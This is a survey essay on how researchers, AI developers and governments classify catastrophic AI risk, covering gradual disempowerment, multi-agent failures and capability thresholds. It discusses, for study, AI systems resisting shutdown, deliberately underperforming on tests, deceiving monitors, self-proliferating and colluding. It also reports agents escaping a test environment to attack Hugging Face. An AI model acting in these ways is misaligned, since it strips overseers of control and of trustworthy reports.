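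She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and hackers use household devices as weapons. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

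In this scenario, unlike in the Production Web, life gets visibly worse long before the end. It also finishes with a sudden collapse, much like Christiano's "bang". Its main contribution to the sorting of risks is to include ordinary social harms among the causes of existential catastrophe. Researchers who study surveillance or biased algorithms and those who study extinction had often regarded each other's subjects as outside their field. Kasirzadeh argues that this separation leaves gaps, because harms can combine in ways that neither group is watching for.

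Most of her evidence comes from other complex systems. The failure of one power station can overload the next, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses. These comparisons show that cascades happen, but not that an AI-induced cascade would be permanent. She answers the objection that humanity recovered from the collapse of earlier civilizations by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but the world recovered from the worst of the disruption, so it doesn't support the most important claim, that the damage would be permanent.

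Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators could watch for warning signs in each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She does not say where the critical thresholds are, and calls for simulations to test the idea. Until someone runs them, it will be hard to tell whether a society is close to collapse or just has many problems.

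More recently, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticized gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This seems to be a problem for the 2040 story, because advanced chips depend on international supply chains, stable electricity and heavy investment, which a world split into hostile trading blocs might have trouble providing. It's less of a problem for scenarios in which the economy booms.

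### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of a booming scenario. David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 report with Critch, co-authored it. The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improves in small steps and no AI ever plots to take over.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the premise that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. People can steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. Even the cruellest governments of the past depended on human labour and cooperation, which limited how badly they could treat everyone and for how long. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and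 people will be less able to steer them.

The economy is their most detailed example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century about 60% of that output has gone to paying workers. So people mostly make things for other people, and they can buy those things because somebody needs their labour. Once machines replace the workers, they stop receiving that money unless a government redistributes it on an unprecedented scale.

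Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human oversight will be slower than its rivals. Copying a trained AI costs much less than training another person. Employers of people have to pay taxes and obey labour laws that don't apply to software. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace. This could begin before the AI is any good at the job.

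The outcome could take two forms. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but their share of the economy shrinks until nearly all activity serves purposes they neither chose nor understand. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems can outbid them. Critch and Krueger's 2020 definition, which counts only extinction, would exclude relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call this form an enormous loss of human potential, so it can qualify as an existential catastrophe under the wider definition even if nobody's standard of living falls.

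"Gradual Disempowerment" extends the Production Web scenario to culture and the state. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. AI could also give the government more influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organize. Companies can spend their growing wealth on politics and advertising to prevent limits on AI. The economy, culture and the state might otherwise have corrected one another, but in this scenario all three reduce human influence.

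Kulveit and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from economic theory and history, and some of it counts against their argument. The share of income going to workers stayed steady through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, which suggests that people are good at finding new work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the thinking to people, whereas AI may do nearly all of the thinking as well. Someone using a calculator, for example, still had to know which sum to do. Whether AI will be different is an empirical question that a century of data about other machines can't settle.

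Later in 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* listed "gradual loss of control" as a separate catastrophic pathway, which it describes as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. The description follows the accumulative hypothesis, with small disruptions and a final trigger, but the flowchart shows people losing their jobs and then being unable to afford what they need. The category therefore combines a route in which society collapses with one in which it prospers without its people, and the two would need rather different warning signs.

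### Failures between AI systems

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorted failures by the incentives of the AI systems involved. They distinguish three types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Systems with compatible goals fail to act together | Two self-driving cars follow different rules about who gives way |
| Conflict | Systems with different goals harm each other or bystanders | Two automated defence systems escalate a false alarm |
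| Collusion | Systems cooperate when people want them to compete or check each other | Rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high |

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025) lists seven risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion between AI systems: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilizing dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency and multi-agent security. Because of these factors, a group of systems can be dangerous even if each one passed its tests alone.

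Unlike Critch and Russell's Type 1, this scheme doesn't classify failures by who is accountable. A single company could own all the systems and they could still fail to coordinate, which Critch and Krueger would have called a single/multi problem. Speed doesn't matter either, since automated traders can crash a market in minutes.

Multi-agent failures are easier to study than the slow scenarios because researchers can already observe small ones. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes MAST, a project that examined 1,600 annotated records of language-model agents working in groups, drawn from seven software frameworks, and identified 14 ways the groups failed. These were engineering failures, so they don't show that groups of agents are a danger to humanity. If anything, agents that often fail to finish a job together are poorly suited to running an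 economy without people. A more worrying sign came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

We learn little about gradual disempowerment from either kind of evidence. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether two agents collude, but they can't easily test whether a country would still look after its citizens after thirty years of not needing them.

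### Would aligned AI prevent all this?

Several critics of the Production Web, including Christiano, thought it described ordinary misalignment. They argued that an AI that really served a company's shareholders would not let them run out of oxygen. An aligned automated chief executive would warn the board where things were heading and seek a deal with the other companies, whose owners would also be about to die. Governments would likewise have a strong reason to act if their AI advisers honestly warned them that everyone was about to die. The United States, its allies and China control much of the world's economy and most of its military power, and there are few enough of them to bargain. On this view, solving alignment for one person and one system removes most of the risk, and aligned systems can then help people solve the rest.

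This objection is serious, especially for Critch, because he expects companies to solve much of single/single alignment on their own. He replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first, the automated executive checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to check less often. The software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because competitors have done the same. Every board wishes the others would stop. A small shortfall in alignment also matters more when a system makes many decisions. If each decision independently has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, the chance that a million decisions are all acceptable is practically zero.

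Christiano answered that a system which keeps the board happy from day to day, while drifting away from what the board really wants, is a standard example of misalignment. He seems right to call it that, but Critch's point still holds, because the boards in Critch's story knowingly choose the worse-aligned system under pressure from one another. One commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work the checks require. If a small team can do them in a couple of days, the main problem is competition, and requiring everyone to do them might be enough. If they take nearly as much effort as training the system did, people need better alignment methods.

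The two also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep human values. Christiano thought the disadvantage was tiny. He estimated that if an owner reinvested 95% of their income while everyone else reinvested 99%, the owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is only about 31%, which makes his point stronger. An owner could therefore spend a good deal on human welfare and remain important for a very long time. Critch replied that the early stages matter more. A ruthless group within one country might gain an advantage too small to alarm regulators, and rival countries might then tolerate similar groups of their own. In this 2021 exchange, Critch put the chance that such a race would end in extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover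 by a single AI at about 3% or less.

The advisers could also be honest but wrong. In one version of the flash war, each country's AI recommends instant retaliation and sincerely assures its leaders that this won't lead to disaster. Carl Shulman, another of the critics, doubted that leaders would give such complete control of nuclear weapons to a system so bad at forecasting. The counterargument is that leaders may trust a system in war because it has done well at everything else, and that armed forces have a history of overconfidence.

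The objection has less force against gradual disempowerment. An AI that faithfully serves its owner has no particular reason to protect people who own nothing. Perfect alignment could keep shareholders alive and in charge while everyone else lost their wages and political influence. That would be terrible, but it is arguably a concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. The owners would lose control too only if something else happened, such as delegating so much that they no longer understood what their companies did, or AI systems coming to own themselves. Kulveit and colleagues mention both possibilities, but this part of their argument most needs some misalignment.

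A related objection to Christiano's essay is that a half-controlled world wouldn't last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do so, they would soon lose everything else. But people can only use AI to fix these problems if they can tell whether its proposed solutions are any good, and Christiano argues that trial and error can't provide that judgement.

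### Would owners and voters notice?

Even if the AI gave no warning, people would still see that they had lost their jobs, and in a democracy they could vote for higher taxes on AI profits or a ban on automated companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite two precedents for cooperation, the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which rivals signed during the Cold War because both sides stood to gain.

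Defenders of the gradual scenarios mostly accept that people would notice something, but argue that noticing may not be enough. Christiano expects populist reform movements that don't know what to aim at. In the Production Web, everyone eventually understands the danger, but a shutdown would cut off their own food supply. Christiano said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI research, that people would have no alternative to the system they had built, that the system would be strong enough to stop them, and that nearly every actor in the world, counting the machines, would oppose going back.

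The gradual scenarios probably depend most on timing, because people's votes and labour must largely lose their influence before the harm becomes obvious. While voters still have power, they are getting richer and the harm is hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues make a decent case for this in relative disempowerment, since economic growth would hide the loss of influence. Their case is less convincing for absolute disempowerment, because mass unemployment is very visible and would presumably begin while most governments still faced elections. The objection applies even more strongly to Kasirzadeh's scenario, because her world of 2040 is plainly in trouble. She answers that people who no longer trust any source of information will not agree on what the trouble is.

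### Can "structural" absorb anything?

Almost every disaster has incentives somewhere behind it, such as a terrorist's grievances or a careless engineer's deadline. If that is enough to make a risk structural, the category covers almost every risk and explains little. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post, accepts part of this objection. One could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but the boundaries would be vague, and the category would overlap with accidents and misuse.

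The term "structural" also raises a worry about blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. To him, "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. A company that knowingly cut its safety testing might welcome that description. Another commenter took the post to be about negligence, in which people ignore a serious chance of a disaster they don't intend. Negligence falls between accident and misuse, and may account for much of what writers call structural.

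The best reply is to ask, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, whether a change in one party's behaviour would have made much difference. This test excludes a lone terrorist, and an engineer whose colleagues would have done the job properly. A company can still be to blame for its part in a race that would have continued without it. The answer may depend on which party one picks. If the leading developer dropped out of an AI race, the others might well slow down, while the departure of the fifth-placed company might change nothing.

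Keeping the three labels apart also helps. The table applies them to some of the cases above.

| Case | Structural cause? | Gradual? | Needs several AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Production Web, slow version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flash war | Yes | No | No, one faulty detector is enough |
| Nuclear war after AI exposes submarines | Yes | The pressure builds slowly, the war is quick | No |
| One AI takes over across several decades | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
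| Two cars collide because their rules differ | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

Each label implies a different kind of remedy: agreements between rivals for structural causes, long-term monitoring for gradual change, and joint testing for failures between systems. Grouping all five cases under "structural" or "systemic" risk makes sense for a developer that wants to know which problems it can't solve alone. It is much less helpful to a government, which would have to deal with all five and need to know whether it had minutes or decades to do so.

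## Dangerous-capability thresholds in developers' safety policies

AI developers sort risks because they must decide what to check before releasing a model. From 2023 on, the leading companies wrote safety policies around *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add safeguards. These policies sort risks by what a model can do, rather than by who means harm or how quickly the harm unfolds. This is convenient for companies because they can test a model's abilities before release but can't test the economy it will enter.

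### From a catastrophe back to an ability

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), written by 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out much of the reasoning behind these policies. It starts with the harm, which might be tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption such as a war between states. It then works back to the abilities a model would need to contribute to that harm, which researchers can test for. For example, a model would have to give usable instructions to help with a bioweapon, and it might have to find a weakness in the system that contains it to escape.

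Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous abilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. They do not claim that the list is complete. A model with situational awareness can tell, for instance, whether it is in a test or in real use. Self-proliferation means breaking out of the system the model runs on and paying for its own computing power.

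"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. A capability threshold can therefore cover several routes to catastrophe. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could help a criminal attack a hospital, or it could break out of its developer's servers. Google DeepMind's four areas of risk, which are divided by who intends the harm, would separate these cases, but here both fall under the same capability.

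Intent still matters under the rule. Shevlane and colleagues also want *alignment evaluations*, which test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, and they expect these to be harder to build than capability evaluations. A model may say it doesn't mind being shut down and still resist when it has a real chance to.

### The three policies in December 2026

The main policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind maintains. The table gives the latest published version of each as of the start of December 2026.

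| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main risk categories | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
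| Added | Self-improvement as a separate category; five research categories (2025) | Safety roadmap and regular risk reports (February 2026) | Deceptive alignment (February 2025); manipulation (September 2025); lower thresholds (April 2026) |
| Removed or demoted | Persuasion removed; nuclear and radiological risks demoted (2025) | Promise to pause alone if safeguards fall short (February 2026) | Autonomy as a separate category (February 2025) |
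| Main reason given | Concentrate on severe risks that it can measure | Keep what worked, and be more open and accountable | Apply new research, and catch less extreme risks sooner |

OpenAI's first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In 2025, the company introduced five criteria for a *tracked category*, meaning one that it tests for and prepares safeguards against:

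- *Plausible*: somebody can describe how AI would lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely follow the ability that matters.
- *Severe*: the harm would be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: people could not do the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it.

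OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework, saying it would address the problem through product rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The framework's fifth criterion, that the harm be immediate or irremediable, may be another reason, since propaganda usually works slowly and a society has time to respond.

OpenAI also split up its model autonomy category. It tracks self-improvement because a sudden acceleration of AI research could be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to undo. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became *research categories*, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet treat as fully developed threat models. Nuclear and radiological risks also became research categories, and OpenAI notes that work on them must account for classified information.

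The 2025 version also changed the release rule. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. It can now release a model at the *High* threshold if safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Some experts welcomed the clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns.

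OpenAI may be preparing a third version of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite had begun after a model called Astra came close to the *Critical* threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by the start of December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated Astra the company's first model at Critical under the existing 2025 framework. That framework calls for a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the September post describes the safeguards OpenAI then required. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds new procedures rather than new risk categories. It introduces *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and demands stronger evidence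 of alignment during training.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework to cover persuasion. Google DeepMind (2024) had begun with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added harmful manipulation, which the company said built on its research into how AI manipulates people. The 2025 update also expanded the treatment of misalignment, for fear that models might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down. Developers are likely to use such models to build further AI, which would make the interference more serious.

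The 2026 version combines misalignment with AI research. It also adds *tracked capability levels*, which cover significant but less than severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, uses "tracked" for the most serious categories. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The policy has no separate threshold for severe misalignment and covers it through the thresholds for AI research.

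Anthropic changed the structure of its policy more than the list of risks. Under the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that had passed a threshold could go into use only with the safeguards required for that threshold. The February 2026 version instead relies on a roadmap of planned safety work and on risk reports, some of which outsiders review. It moves the old safety levels to an appendix and separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Before this version, Anthropic had promised reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so as not to rely solely on its capability assessments.

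### From a pathogen to a threshold

Biological misuse shows how a developer gets from a route to a rule. In OpenAI's case, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Describe the route. A few people with little training use an AI to make a known pathogen, release it and kill thousands.
2. Find what stops them now. Many such people lack expert knowledge and laboratory skill, both of which an AI might supply.
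3. Turn the missing help into a threshold. A model reaches High if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The comparison is with what they could do using the tools of 2021.
4. Test the model. Since nobody can ask volunteers to make anthrax, researchers have to use questions and safer tasks as stand-ins.
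5. Attach safeguards. A model at High needs strong security during development and protection against misuse before outsiders can use it.

A model reaches the Critical threshold through either of two more advanced capabilities: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst agents on the US government's list, or operating laboratory equipment and completing the whole process without human help. OpenAI thinks the spread of an ability to create such threats could cause millions of deaths.

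The baseline in step 3 matters. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points. Each increase looks small, but the fifth model adds ten points compared with 2021. Google likewise measures the help a model gives against a world without generative AI, but it may also consider what rival models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If similar models with weak safeguards are already public, Google counts the added risk as probably low. Each company could then reasonably judge that its own release made little difference, even if the combined effect of all the releases was large.

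Step 4 is the weakest step. A model might answer every test question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner with contaminated equipment. Tests can also miss abilities. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when asked to reason step by step. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognizes a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses this possibility separately, after its biological and chemical threshold assessments.

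Even with these problems, biology suits the method well because the harm is severe, a pathogen is hard to contain once released, and the risk depends on a particular kind of help from the model.

### What a test of one model cannot measure

Shevlane and colleagues leave out structural risks because these depend so heavily on things outside the model. Two of them had already written about such risks: Allan Dafoe co-wrote the 2019 case for looking at structure, and Paul Christiano wrote "What failure looks like". The paper also leaves out models that do important work incompetently, since ordinary accuracy tests already cover much of that.

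It is hard to set a capability threshold for the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it results from AI being useful, and a threshold for usefulness would catch every successful product. Better evidence would come from tracking society for years, for example by measuring how much income still goes to workers and how many decisions officials still understand.

Capability tests can also miss harm that arises from interactions among firms. In the Production Web, each company's software could refuse to discuss pathogens, write no malware and obey its managers, and the companies could still collectively use up the drinking water. A developer can test some groups of agents, as OpenAI now does by having teams of its strongest models try to escape their containment or contact agents they should have no access to. But it can't run the same test on the combined systems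 of its competitors and their customers, some of which don't exist yet.

Developers can measure their own speed in a race. Under OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google may judge whether its AI research thresholds have been reached partly from records of its own progress. Its October 2026 report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts. These measurements could give early warning of a faster race, but they don't show whether a rival will respond by testing less.

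Shevlane and colleagues warn that testing could worsen a race between developers, because a company that learns from a competitor's results that it is behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. They suggest that developers could report alignment problems promptly but report dangerous capabilities only after a model passes some high threshold.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A threshold in one company's policy doesn't bind the others. Google says some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends exceptional security but says the whole field must adopt it. Strict safeguards also cost money. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

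Anthropic rewrote its policy partly to address this problem. The old policy led many people to think the company had committed to pause regardless of what its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, responds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones. The objection is that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and competition is what makes a pause hard.

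In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI narrowly supports Anthropic's revised policy. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, and it values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. This assessment seems right. The revision may have done little harm if Anthropic would have broken its promise anyway, but it also removed an example that critics could use to press other developers.

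Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. The first proposed threshold depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, rather than on whether the model can do a particular harm. If the leading companies agreed, they could use a test to decide when to slow down together, but the test couldn't make them agree or show whether a company outside the agreement was keeping to it.

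### The argument over a narrow list

OpenAI defends its short list by saying that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm, and that a high bar gives the worst risks the attention they deserve. Other safety work covers lesser harms. Google similarly leaves risks outside its framework to its general AI principles. Another argument for a short list is that a policy able to stop a release needs a test with a definite result, and a product team would struggle to test whether humanity is slowly losing influence.

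Critics reply that a risk can be dangerous even if it is hard to measure. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks, and called its list of changes incomplete. The idea of severe harm had also narrowed. Shevlane and colleagues had included a serious decline in public debate and the disempowerment of governments and citizens, whereas OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and economic damage. The next table shows where the nine abilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues ended up.

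| Ability listed in 2023 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Tracked | Critical level |
| Acquiring weapons | Tracked for biology and chemistry; research for nuclear and radiological | Critical level, and a lower tracked level |
| AI development | Tracked | Critical levels |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Critical level, exploratory |
| Deception | Research, under undermining safeguards | Partly covered by the stealth level |
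| Situational awareness | No separate entry | Tracked level |
| Long-term planning | Research, under long-range autonomy | No separate entry |
| Self-proliferation | Research | No separate entry |
| Political strategy | None | None |

Persuasion is the best test of the dispute because two companies looked at the same ability and made opposite choices within about five months. Measurement can't fully explain the difference. By 2023, Google DeepMind already had a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. In 2025, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Getting someone to say one word is still very different from swaying an election, and Google calls its threshold exploratory.

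The companies seem to differ more over what to do about slow harm. Google accepts that manipulation works more slowly than some other dangers and that society can defend itself, but it treats this as a reason for lighter security rather than for leaving the risk out. That approach is better if the aim is to notice danger early, while OpenAI's makes more sense if every extra category weakens the rules for the rest. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements and has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control.

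The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the critics some support. OpenAI had treated long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research categories rather than fully tracking them, and a sealed test environment then failed to contain OpenAI's own agents. The company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Full tracking might not have prevented the attack, since it also depended on hacking ability, which OpenAI did track. But the company had less time to study these behaviours than its categories implied.

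## How governments and international bodies classify AI risk

A company's capability threshold binds only that company, which can change it. Governments began drawing up their own lists of AI risks in 2023, and some of those lists now carry legal duties. Officials took a good deal from earlier research. In the British case, footnotes show exactly what they took. In other cases, the only evidence is a resemblance between the list and the research, or a researcher who worked on both.

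### Two ways to lose control, under one heading

In November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out two main subjects, misuse and loss of control, and pointed to the OECD and other bodies for work on wider harms. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the week before the summit, has three categories:

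- *Societal harms*: unreliable information, disrupted labour markets and biased models.
- *Misuse*: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation.
- *Loss of control*: people hand important decisions to AI and can't easily take them back, or AI systems actively seek influence.

These categories are defined in different ways. Intent separates misuse from societal harm, so false information counts as misuse if somebody spreads it on purpose and as societal harm if a chatbot makes it up by accident. Loss of control is defined by its outcome, and could begin with a terrorist's instructions, a badly learned goal or ordinary commercial pressure.

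The third category joins routes from earlier work that researchers had mostly kept apart. For the slow handover, the notes cite Christiano's "What failure looks like" and Critch's 2021 post on multipolar failure. For AI that seeks influence, they cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking, and research on specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Christiano also sat on the panel that reviewed the paper, along with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

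Officials had a reason to combine the two, since an AI that already makes many important decisions could more easily gain more influence. But they left out Critch's ending, in which automated companies use up the drinking water and the oxygen, and Christiano's, in which the machines stop obeying. In the government's version, AI systems steer society against its long-term interests, and people find this as hard to stop as climate change.

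The paper also lists *cross-cutting risk factors*, conditions that could make several risks worse. They include unsolved technical problems, missing safety standards, races between developers and concentrated market power. The list is much like the second tier in Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, which treated races as a cause of other failures. But the paper's notes to this passage cite different research on races, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

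The discussion of loss of control calls the possible result "permanent and catastrophic". It mentions extinction only in a note, which quotes the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which draws on talks with more than 50 experts, is more direct, concluding that there is too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts think one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

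The annex also describes five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI systems do what their operators expect, but unemployment and poverty still rise. This is the economic displacement route from the early lists, without any misalignment.

The main paper's "overarching risk" is a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny future generations its benefits. Oddly, this risk isn't in any of the three categories. A permanent loss of those benefits is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, and commenters on the 2021 survey had argued about whether to count disasters caused by a lack of AI. The officials probably just didn't want to seem opposed to the technology. The paper, which the UK government (2023) published to inform discussion at the summit, does not represent government policy.

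### Loss of control as a malfunction

The summit also led to a regular scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide these categories as follows.

| Category | Sections in the 2026 edition |
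|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; human autonomy |

The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the second edition to concentrate on *emerging risks*, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A new United Nations scientific panel considers the broader concerns.

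Loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, had its own category in the British paper but is now half of another. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for it: the system has certain abilities, such as deceiving its monitors or copying itself; it tends to use them against people's wishes; and its *deployment environment* gives it an opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI with access to cloud servers has somewhere to copy itself, unlike a customer-service chatbot.

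The first two parts resemble the capability and alignment evaluations that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. The third is useful because a customer or regulator can restrict an AI's permissions without understanding how the model works.

"Malfunction" is a poor name for some of what the section covers. Someone might design or instruct an AI to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Some users who grow attached to a chatbot may want to free it for ethical reasons. In these cases the AI would be working as that person intended. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper would classify a deliberate release as misuse. Bengio and colleagues consider misalignment the more common concern, which may be why they put the whole subject under malfunctions.

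The three headings closely match the categories of misuse, accident and structure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed in 2019. Dafoe was among the many informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, but that doesn't show the categories came from him. Other researchers had closer ties to the report, including three members of its writing group: Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". Stuart Russell was a senior adviser.

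Even so, the risk chapter has no section on gradual disempowerment. The nearest section, on human autonomy, is more about individuals, and covers weaker critical thinking, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking, and lonely users of companion apps. Concentration of power has no section either, although the Indian minister's foreword lists it among the subjects the edition reviews, and Saeri and colleagues' experts had ranked it third of 24 risks. Shared authors are therefore much weaker evidence of borrowing than a citation is.

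The report is only advisory. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to comment on it, but Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the governments involved don't necessarily share their views.

### What Europe means by "systemic"

Official lists use the word "systemic" differently, so comparing their headings can mislead. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society. They note that the EU's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is therefore a malicious-use risk in the international report and a systemic risk in the EU. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the international report but is not one of the risks that the EU singles out.

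The EU's list is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) came out in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other risks. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, a provider lists possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society before a major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. These harms can range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is.

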